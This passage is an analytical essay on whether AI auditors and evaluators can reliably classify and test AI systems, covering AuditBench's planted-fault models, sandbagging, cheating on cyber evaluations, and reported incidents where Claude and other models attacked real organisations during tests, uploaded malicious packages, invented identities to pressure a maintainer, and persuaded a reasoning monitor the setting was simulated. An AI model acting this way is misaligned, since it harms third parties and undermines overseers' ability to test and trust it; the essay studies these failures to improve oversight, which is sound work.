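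Both reviews applied the same law to the same companies, so the gap must come largely from how hard the reviewers looked, what they knew to look for, and how they treated doubtful cases. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Employers that wrongly decided they were exempt would have been among the hardest to catch, because they would have disclosed nothing.

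### Vague rules, self-classification or lack of skill?

None of these studies separates the three causes, and their figures measure different things, so any percentage split would be guesswork, though a rough ranking is still possible.

Vague rules are probably the main reason competent people with all the facts disagree, and better drafting can help. In appliedAI's sample, software that detects cyberattacks was high-risk at one organisation and unclear at another, depending on whether each organisation counted as critical infrastructure. The Council's draft stated that purely cybersecurity components are not safety components, and that sentence alone would have put both systems outside the high-risk class.

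Self-classification is the most likely source of undetected errors, because the company with the most to gain from a lower class makes the first decision. The appliedAI Institute cites a 2021 estimate, prepared for the Commission, that a 50-person firm would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year on compliance for one high-risk product. In 2023, appliedAI had assumed that companies in doubt would choose the high-risk class to be safe. That assumption looks optimistic given the New York employers that disclosed nothing, though some of them surely had nothing to disclose.

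Lack of skill seems to matter less for obvious cases, such as CV rankers, than for product law and for officials who check other people's classifications. Better auditors could fix this problem, since they would know which product laws to read and would ask the call router's provider exactly what it bases its routing on. But they would still have to wait for a court to define "task", and they might never see the router if its provider had already decided that it was not high-risk.

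## How well can experts test advanced models for danger?

An auditor can classify a CV-ranking system by checking it against a list of high-risk uses. Classifying a general-purpose model by its capabilities requires tests, and the results are hard to check because usually nobody knows the right answer. Researchers get around this by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether an auditor can find it.

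### Searching for a planted fault

Earlier studies had produced only a handful of models with planted faults, too few to compare auditing methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models. Each has one of 14 bad habits, such as flattering its users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. The researchers made four versions for each habit, varying how they trained the habit into the model and how they trained the model not to admit it.

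The auditor was also an AI, an agent running on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could hold ordinary conversations with the model under test, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it submitted ten guesses, and a second AI counted the audit as a success if any of them described the planted habit. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

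| What the agent could use | Audits that found the habit |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated tester with stock scenarios | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus one of three tools in which another AI writes many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |

Ten guesses make these figures flattering. On the other hand, a stronger model would probably have made a better auditor.

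The averages don't show how much the agent's success varied between faults. With conversation alone, it found a habit concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. Giving the agent Petri's transcripts lowered the first figure to 37 and raised the second to 41.

Repeating an audit helps less than it seems to. If each audit has a 17-in-64 chance of finding the deference habit, ten independent audits have about a 95% chance of finding it at least once. But the auditor would then have 100 guesses, most of them wrong, and no list of correct answers to check them against.

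The experiment also didn't test whether the agent could tell a faulty model from a sound one, which a real auditor has to do. All 56 models had a planted fault, and the agent's instructions were to identify it, so the success rates don't show how often it would report a fault in a sound model.

More access to the models did not reliably improve the results. Tools that read or alter a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one of the easier groups of models, but in harder groups they made little difference or made results worse. Some tools produced good clues that the agent never used, could not pick out from the noise, or failed to turn into a correct guess. The AI Assurance Levels in the earlier proposal by Brundage and colleagues give auditors more confidence as their access increases, but that confidence is justified only if they can interpret what they see.

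The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits of the least resistant models, but its advantage largely disappeared with the most resistant ones. A firm that tested the tool only on the least resistant models would greatly overestimate its effectiveness.

### What testers fail to draw out

Tests may underestimate a model's dangerous abilities, for example by giving it too little computing power. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit on the computing power an AI agent may use changes its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast AI seems to be progressing. Two competent auditors could therefore put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold because one allowed it more computing power, and an attacker might use more than either.

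Models can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so evaluators cannot tell from a low score alone whether a model is unable to do something or is holding back. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

Scores can also overstate what a model can do. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut that exists only in the exercise gets credit for a skill it has not shown. Auditors have to read what the model did as well as count its successes, and a single run can last many hours.

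### When testers make the mistakes

In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the exercises, in which Claude had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, although it recognised that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

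Anthropic then had trouble finding out how often this had happened. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the omission only while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the incidents. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

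Anthropic also had to correct its diagnosis. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures and said that Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had acted recklessly. Anthropic regretted having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

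AISI's own mishap in July 2026 was different, because AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet. Its cyber tests routinely allowed such access at the time but no longer do, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

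AISI lists several mistakes of its own. In some runs, a faulty task description led the model to treat the exercise as unsolvable within its scope. AISI had not built live monitoring for the runs. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and the security team noticed them on 28 July because of unusual network traffic. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

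Both organisations are among the most experienced testers in the world, so there is little reason to expect a newly accredited firm to make fewer mistakes. The mistakes also exposed a problem for auditors, because they revealed misconduct more severe than anything Anthropic's audits before release had warned of. The company had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended, in which case the results would have made Mythos 5 look better behaved than it was.

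### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic later rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a proper simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in roughly 30%. The improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might be safer than Mythos 5, or merely better at recognising a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains the better behaviour, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

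A model that recognises a test can mislead auditors in either direction. They will wrongly clear it if it behaves well only because it picks up signs of being watched, and they may raise a false alarm if it behaves badly because it treats the scenario as one where nobody can get hurt.

Auditors could try to remove the clues, but there are many. In April 2026 AISI reported on an AI agent it had put in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running the test, inferred the identity of one of its staff and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

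Auditors also cannot settle the matter by reading the model's reasoning. When Anthropic edited the transcript of the incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An automated monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the incident, because Mythos 5's claim that its world was simulated was persuasive enough to deceive it.

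In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the July exercise in simulation and found the same mismatch. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers showed a similar but weaker pattern. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. This will produce some false alarms, but otherwise describing a test as simulated could excuse almost anything a model did in it.

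### How much can a clean record prove?

Suppose a tester avoids all these problems and runs *n* tests without seeing a failure. If the tests are independent and the model fails each one with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*.

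| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million tests with no failures. This is feasible when each test is a question with a one-word answer, but infeasible for the exercises in Anthropic's incidents, where each run took between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

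AISI's July runs illustrate how little a short clean record proves. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs, or about nine runs each. A model with nine clean runs could still misbehave up to 28% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Some of AISI's were not, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Thousands of questions generated from one template are not independent either. A model that handles the template well may pass them all, so the tester learns little more than a few questions would have shown.

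The tests must also represent how people will use the model, which is harder to arrange. The three incidents from Anthropic's first search involved six runs, or about one for every 23,500 transcripts searched. At that rate, an auditor who ran 1,000 tests would have had a 4% chance of seeing at least one case. But when Anthropic recreated one such situation, Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm about four times out of five. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first covers several models and many kinds of exercise, while the second covers one model in one situation. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, an auditor also has to know how often users will create such situations. Anthropic says that designing evaluations that are representative of a model's behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

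### A certificate based on sampling

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose turning this kind of sampling into a legal certificate. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of input variations the system must tolerate. The developer then samples the system's behaviour within that range and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if that bound is no higher than the limit. This would give AI auditors the pass mark they lack, and anyone who doubted a certificate could repeat the test.

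The measurement uses an existing tool called RoMA. It takes an input that the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the system's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be rescaled to follow one, the tool uses the curve to estimate how often the system would misclassify an altered copy.

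RoMA uses the bell curve to estimate tiny failure rates from few samples. If the scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a failure occurs at 0.5, the threshold is six standard deviations above the average, which on a bell curve corresponds to about one failure in a billion. A thousand samples might be enough to estimate the curve, whereas a thousand tests without a failure would only put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. The extra precision comes from assuming that the curve holds far beyond any observed score.

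A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results for many inputs and adds a margin of error. Levy and Perl illustrate it with an emergency braking system for cars and borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. The example is a proof of concept without results from a real vehicle, and the test would need too many images to be practical. The margin of error comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. Reducing it to one in a billion with 99% confidence requires ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) images, or about 2.3 billion billion. A computer that checked a billion images a second would need more than 70 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative, but not that it makes their own example infeasible.

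The procedure in the braking example also leaves out pedestrians the system failed to detect in the first place, which is surely the failure a road-safety authority would most want to count. It starts from images in which the system detected the pedestrian, and measures how easily small disturbances change that result.

General-purpose models violate more of the assumptions. When researchers put random typing errors into the input of language models, the scores often fail the test for a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. The estimates may still be good. In one comparison they came within 0.17 percentage points of the true value, which is accurate enough to enforce a limit of 5% but not one in a million.

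The certificate also covers only random variation within an agreed range of inputs. A chatbot has no such range, and someone seeking help with a cyberattack will keep looking for wording that works rather than choosing words at random. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor format changes made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. They exclude deliberate attacks, unfamiliar inputs and fairness from the certificate, so it could not clear a chatbot of cyber risk or the CV ranker of discrimination. The certificate looks more useful for narrow systems such as image classifiers, provided the limit is modest.

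### How fast a result expires

The faster AI improves, the sooner a test result goes out of date. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. At the first rate, the tasks become almost three times as long in a year, and at the second, almost six times. Newer models then exceeded the second estimate as well.

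AISI's practice networks have become outdated just as quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while OpenAI's two newer models solved it in every completed run. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

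Suppose a regulator classified a model as dangerous if it solved Zero Energy. A programming assistant built on GPT-5.6 Sol would be in the lower class, but it would move to the higher one the day its provider switched to GPT-6 Astra, even if its name and users stayed the same. AISI was testing the older model in late July and had published results on the newer one by the end of September, so an annual audit of the assistant could easily miss the change.

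Irregular, another evaluator, found a similar jump when it tested models on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. On hard challenges it rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels may be a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. A threshold based on such labels could rank models in the wrong order.

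The December result also contains a tester's error. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a mistake in setting up Zero Energy gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which by the same arithmetic as before means a success rate of 78% or more with 95% confidence, but only on the network as AISI set it up. More runs would narrow the range but wouldn't remove the head start. The result is still strong evidence of a dangerous ability, because the fastest run took little more than five hours and about $50 of computing power. But a regulator with a precise threshold would have to ask for the test to be repeated.

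### Testing the model or the whole system

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber safeguards for the test, and nobody was defending the network. AISI says that its practice networks generally lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. These conditions are sensible for finding out what a model can do, but the results do not show what a customer could do with the public product against a well-defended company. Anthropic checked its safeguards against its three main incidents and found that the cyber filters on one released model would have blocked all three, while the safeguards in a coding product would have blocked two. A model may therefore belong in one class on its own and in another as part of a product.

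An auditor of the product has to examine how the model, the surrounding software and the people using it work together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed the literature on such audits in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. They selected 58 documents from 4,259. Of those 58, 65.5% propose or outline an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 30% deal with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. Some claim to audit a system but measure only its model. For example, one study of programs that detect skin cancer reports the model's sensitivity as if it were the whole system's performance.

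Most of the audits in the review have no external, independent auditor, and nearly 75% are internal. One reason is that developers and managers hold the data and authority an audit needs. The 75% figure must involve some interpretation, since over half of the documents don't identify the auditor. The review also relied mainly on academic databases, searched in November 2024, so it will have missed newer work and much of what commercial auditors do.

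The review does show little agreement on what to examine. The 58 documents contain more than 28 approaches and 33 different qualities to assess, from accuracy to trust, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification.

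## Can accreditation and licensing make AI auditors competent?

Few AI audits are tied to an established standard, so anyone hiring an auditor has little besides reputation to go on. Other professions usually deal with this through accreditation, in which an authority examines an auditing body and formally recognises it as fit for a defined kind of audit. Licensing also makes it illegal to work without permission. Registration, by contrast, may require only a name, a fee and some paperwork.

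### A chain of checkers

Suppose the provider of a CV ranker wants its AI management certified. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the international bodies ISO and IEC, describes how a company should manage its AI systems. A second standard from the same bodies, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, sets requirements for the organisations that certify companies against the first. A national accreditor, such as UKAS in Britain, checks a certification body against ISO/IEC 42006, and the certification body then checks the provider.

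EU law has a similar chain for notified bodies. Article 31 of the AI Act lists the requirements for these bodies, and an authority in each member state checks applicants against the list before designating them. Under Article 37, the European Commission must investigate if there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence.

Each organisation in the accreditation chain mostly examines the procedures of the one below it. If auditors follow every procedure and still pass a CV ranker that penalises career gaps, the accreditor may find nothing wrong, because it does not normally test the ranker again. Accreditors send assessors to watch some audits, and a good assessor might notice that nobody asked about career gaps. But the assessor has to know more about the fault than the auditor does, and accreditors recruit from the same small pool of experts as audit firms do.

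### Judgement or paperwork?

ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The table lists the main requirements from these standards and from Article 31, and what each one tests.

| Requirement | Evidence that would normally satisfy it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Article 31: legal personality, liability insurance, confidentiality | Certificates and written procedures | Paperwork |
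| Article 31: independence from the provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest in the system; no consultancy | Ownership records and contracts | Impartiality |
| Article 31: permanent access to enough staff with experience of the relevant AI systems and data | CVs and employment contracts | Staffing |
| Article 31: enough skill in-house to evaluate subcontractors' work | Reviews of earlier subcontracted work | Judgement, in part |
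| Article 31: "requisite competence in the specific field" | The Article does not specify any | Possibly judgement |
| ISO/IEC 42006: enough time for each audit | A calculation based on the client's size and activities | Resources |
| ISO/IEC 42006 and 17021-1: criteria for auditors' competence, and a process for checking staff against them | Training records, interviews, exams or observed audits | Judgement, if the body chooses exams or observation |

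The last row matters most because the certification body works out the detailed criteria for its auditors and chooses among several ways of checking them. One body might test whether its auditors can find a known fault in a CV ranker, while another might review their degrees and interview them. Both could satisfy the accreditor, and clients could not easily tell the two bodies apart.

ISO/IEC 42006 also covers only audits of management systems. An auditor with this accreditation checks whether the provider has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and followed its own procedures. Someone could do that well without knowing how to test whether the ranker shortlists fewer mothers. Article 31 is more relevant to whether auditors can classify systems, since notified bodies assess particular products, but it sets no exam or maximum error rate. An authority could probably demand a practical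 test under the words "requisite competence", but the Article doesn't require it to.

Staffing and paperwork requirements still do some good. They exclude firms with no AI specialists and leave records that investigators can use when an audit turns out to be wrong.

### Illinois orders an audit

American states began to legislate on AI auditors in 2026, and Illinois went furthest. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

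The audit clause does not specify to whom the auditor must demonstrate this competence. The developer hires the auditor, so in practice the developer judges this first. A firm could probably meet the experience requirement by having hired such experts for earlier work, even if that work turned out badly.

The auditor also only has to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main section, which requires developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The developer itself defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An auditor could therefore find full compliance at a company with a very lax threshold. Checking compliance takes skill, but much less than deciding whether a model is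 dangerous.

The law gives auditors fairly generous access. They may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, or require auditors to read documents on its premises. These restrictions would slow a governance audit and could seriously hamper a technical one, in which testers need to save and compare thousands of outputs.

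Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) object in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". The statute's wording supports them, since it tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to a published set of rules, but the phrase has no definite meaning in frontier AI because nobody has agreed on criteria detailed enough to audit against, as Brundage and colleagues found.

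### California registers auditors and may designate some

California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. The laws impose duties on auditors but do not require developers to hire one, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements".

Under the first law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* page (2026) reproduces, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from 2029 must register with the state's Government Operations Agency, but doesn't have to pass an exam. A covered audit assesses the controls a system needs to comply with state law, so a purely voluntary test of a model's hacking ability probably isn't covered.

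To register, an auditor gives its contact details, the laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The only item that bears on accuracy is a description of the basis for "any claims" the auditor makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods, and an auditor that makes no such claims has nothing to describe. The law leaves the firm to ensure that each audit team has the necessary skills. The agency may adopt further professional standards on competence, so it could introduce a test later.

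The law makes an exception for licensed accountants. It counts them as meeting its standards on independence and competence if they follow their profession's own rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints. Those rules include a duty of professional competence, so the exemption isn't complete, but an accountancy licence is poor evidence that its holder can test a language model. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms, which seems reasonable for checking safety protocols but doubtful for drawing out a model's hidden abilities.

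AB 1405 requires every audit report to describe the audit's limitations, including matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess and material gaps in evidence or access. An auditor who cannot tell whether a system complies must therefore disclose why. The law attaches no consequence to that disclosure, and the provider can keep selling the system.

The second law, SB 813, is more selective. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. It must consider whether applicants can assess risks and choose suitable metrics, employ people with enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies they assess. Applicants must submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks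 and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation, for example if its conduct casts reasonable doubt on its competence.

Under these provisions, an applicant with impressive staff and plausible methods could be designated without showing that it reaches correct verdicts. Once designated, it reports every year on its methods, governance and funding, but the law doesn't require it to report how often it was wrong. Still, the agency writes the application requirements, and nothing in the law prevents it from including a practical test.

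An early draft of the law, on CalMatters' *SB 813* page (2026), would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models for renewable three-year periods. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. A later draft replaced this scheme with a public commission that would have developed standards for assessing AI systems. The final law includes neither the commission nor the presumption, but it lets a court treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

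Dropping the presumption was probably wise while nobody knows how often auditors are wrong, because an injured person would have had to overcome a certificate that might be mistaken. But the presumption was also developers' main reason to seek certification, and the final law lets them ignore designated auditors.

### Virginia, Washington and London

The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), which began as HB 797, gave the commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible. The commission has to consider whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" of risk are available, and to look at licensing only if it recommends a framework. Leaving licensing until then is sensible, because a licence has little value if examiners have nothing to measure applicants against.

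The main audit proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its sponsors introduced it on 23 July and want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules. The duties, including independent audits, would vary with the developer's size. OpenAI has endorsed the plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

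Passage of the federal bill would affect Illinois too. The Illinois law lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal law, if the state has recognised that federal law and its independent audit requirements are at least as strict as Illinois's own.

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification. Anthropic, for example, found its models' break-ins by searching stored transcripts. If a company kept no transcripts, an auditor who arrived a year later could not find such an incident, whatever their credentials.

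In its September 2025 roadmap for trusted third-party AI assurance, the British government considered accrediting assurance companies but judged the field too immature, since accreditors need agreed standards to check companies against. It chose to build up the profession first, through a consortium that would draft a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that different assurance jobs require. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

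A skills framework can at least help universities decide what to teach and employers decide what to look for. It doesn't keep incompetent auditors out of a voluntary market, and an auditor with the listed skills may still miss faults. But the British government was open about the lack of standards, whereas Illinois wrote "generally accepted auditing standards" into law although none existed.

### Who should supervise the auditors?

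Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers of certification and separate endorsements for specialisms. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could hold auditors to account by revoking their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent analysis of auditors' work and publish the results.

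Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, worry more about the standards than about the auditors. They argue that the current way of writing AI standards is actively harmful, partly because it produces many inconsistent standards that soon go out of date. One of their examples is ChatGPT, which had a new underlying model and could interpret and generate images within about a year of its release. A standard written for the original text-only chatbot would have covered only part of the product.

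A standard can also become outdated while the model stays the same. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a language model so that they could carry out multi-step plans. People had assumed that a model that only produced text could not do this, and no internal audit had tested for it. A programming model that is useless to a bioterrorist today may become useful when better software for designing biological molecules appears. Publishing a fixed test can also put its questions into the training data of the models it is supposed to measure.

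These examples show that fixed standards become outdated. Whether an outdated standard is worse than none depends on how people use it. It does harm when a hospital relies on an outdated certificate in place of tests it would otherwise have run itself. But if the hospital would have bought the product without testing it, even an outdated check might catch something.

Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board that keeps revising what auditors look for. The board would have auditors examine how a company builds a model as well as the finished product, and would push companies towards the safety culture expected in aviation and nuclear power. They also suggest that developers record, before training a model, what they expect it to be able to do. An auditor could then compare the predictions with the results. A model that does much more than its developer predicted is a warning sign even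 if it stays below every fixed threshold, because the developer evidently doesn't understand what it has built.

Each proposal would be weak without the other, because a standards board without disciplinary powers could do little about an auditor who keeps using last year's tests, and a disciplinary body with outdated standards might punish an auditor for trying a new and better method. But combining them is awkward, because a body that revokes accreditation needs rules clear enough to defend in court, while Manheim and colleagues want to give auditors more discretion. One solution is to let auditors choose their own methods and judge them by whether they get the right answer in cases where the answer is known.

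Both proposals also have to prevent industry control. Manheim and colleagues think industry-led standards and audits lack credibility. SB 813 requires California's working groups on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies alongside safety experts. The agency would struggle without these engineers' knowledge, but the engineers will help choose who examines their own employers.

### Is there anything to examine?

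Medical licensing exams can test anatomy because anatomists agree on the basics, but AI auditing has much less settled knowledge. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge. It reports that it is notoriously hard to construct evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. An exam written under these conditions might reward candidates for memorising methods that don't work.

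This is a strong objection to a single licence for all AI auditing, but a weaker one to narrower credentials. Statisticians agree on how to calculate whether a CV ranker's shortlisting rates differ by more than chance, and security specialists have well-tested ways of checking who can copy a company's files. Examiners could test both skills now. They have no comparable basis for testing whether an auditor can judge if a model that behaved well in a test would also behave well in use.

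Even a good exam would soon be out of date. The early draft of SB 813 offered designations lasting three years. At the rate Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the cyber tasks that models can complete would become about 200 times as long in that time, though nobody knows whether the rate will hold. An auditor who qualified on the models of 2026 could be examining very different ones in 2029 with the same certificate.

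Credentials that expire sooner and cover only one kind of system would help. A certificate for testing CV rankers might last several years, while one for testing frontier models for cyber risk might need renewal with every new generation of models. Frequent renewal costs money and takes scarce experts away from auditing, so a regulator would have to reserve it for the fields that change fastest.

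### Where auditors come from and who pays them

Many of the people competent to audit frontier models have ties to the companies that build them, so strict conflict-of-interest rules would worsen the shortage of auditors. Brundage and colleagues favour cooling-off periods, which would require people to wait before moving from a developer to an auditor or back.

An earlier version of AB 1405 prohibited an auditor from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only prohibits people from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer can therefore be lenient throughout the audit and apply the day after it ends.

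The final law is stricter about movement the other way, from audited companies to auditing firms. An auditing firm may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the audited company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the matter under audit. This rule excludes fairly little expertise, because a former OpenAI engineer could start auditing Anthropic at once, and could audit parts of OpenAI unrelated to their old job.

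Conflicts of interest over fees are harder to deal with than those over careers. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as professionals who "audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them". Illinois and SB 813 both prohibit payment that depends on the audit's result, but neither rule prevents a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

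Accreditation could even make this kind of shopping easier. Suppose five accredited firms test CV rankers. The strictest misses 10% of discriminatory products and the most lenient misses 40%. A provider that suspects its product is faulty has an incentive to choose the most lenient firm, because customers can't tell that firm's certificate from a stricter firm's. The stricter firms then lose business until they relax their tests, so competition may pull them down towards the minimum standard that accreditation sets.

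A regulator could weaken this pressure by choosing the auditor itself, as the European Commission will do when it entrusts certain assessments to notified bodies at the provider's expense. If somebody measured each firm's error rate, the regulator could also publish the results, and a provider that hired the firm with the 40% miss rate would have to explain the choice to customers and insurers. Accounting, aviation and factory inspection have long experience with auditors paid by the companies they audit, and their record is a better guide to how serious the problem is than the reasoning above.

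### Blind tests with planted faults

Laboratories can already measure their error rates through proficiency testing, in which an outside organisation sends a laboratory samples whose contents the organisation knows and checks the laboratory's results against them. The international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, expects them to take part in these or similar comparisons where available and appropriate. Some laboratories also make the tests blind. The Houston Forensic Science Center, for example, adds mock evidence to its analysts' ordinary casework so that they don't know which cases are tests.

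An accreditor could do the same with AI auditors. It would prepare some systems with a planted fault, such as a CV ranker that penalises career gaps, and some that are sound as far as anyone can tell. Without the sound ones, an auditor who failed every system would get a perfect score. A cooperating company would then hire the auditor to examine one of the systems as if it were an ordinary product. The doctored models in *AuditBench* show that researchers can already build suitable faulty systems.

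If an accreditor plants a fault in a system and tests whether auditors find it, the accreditor can also check their work without being a better auditor than they are, because it already knows the answer. An assessor who only watches an audit has to judge whether the auditor's reasoning was good, so someone must then check the assessor's judgment too.

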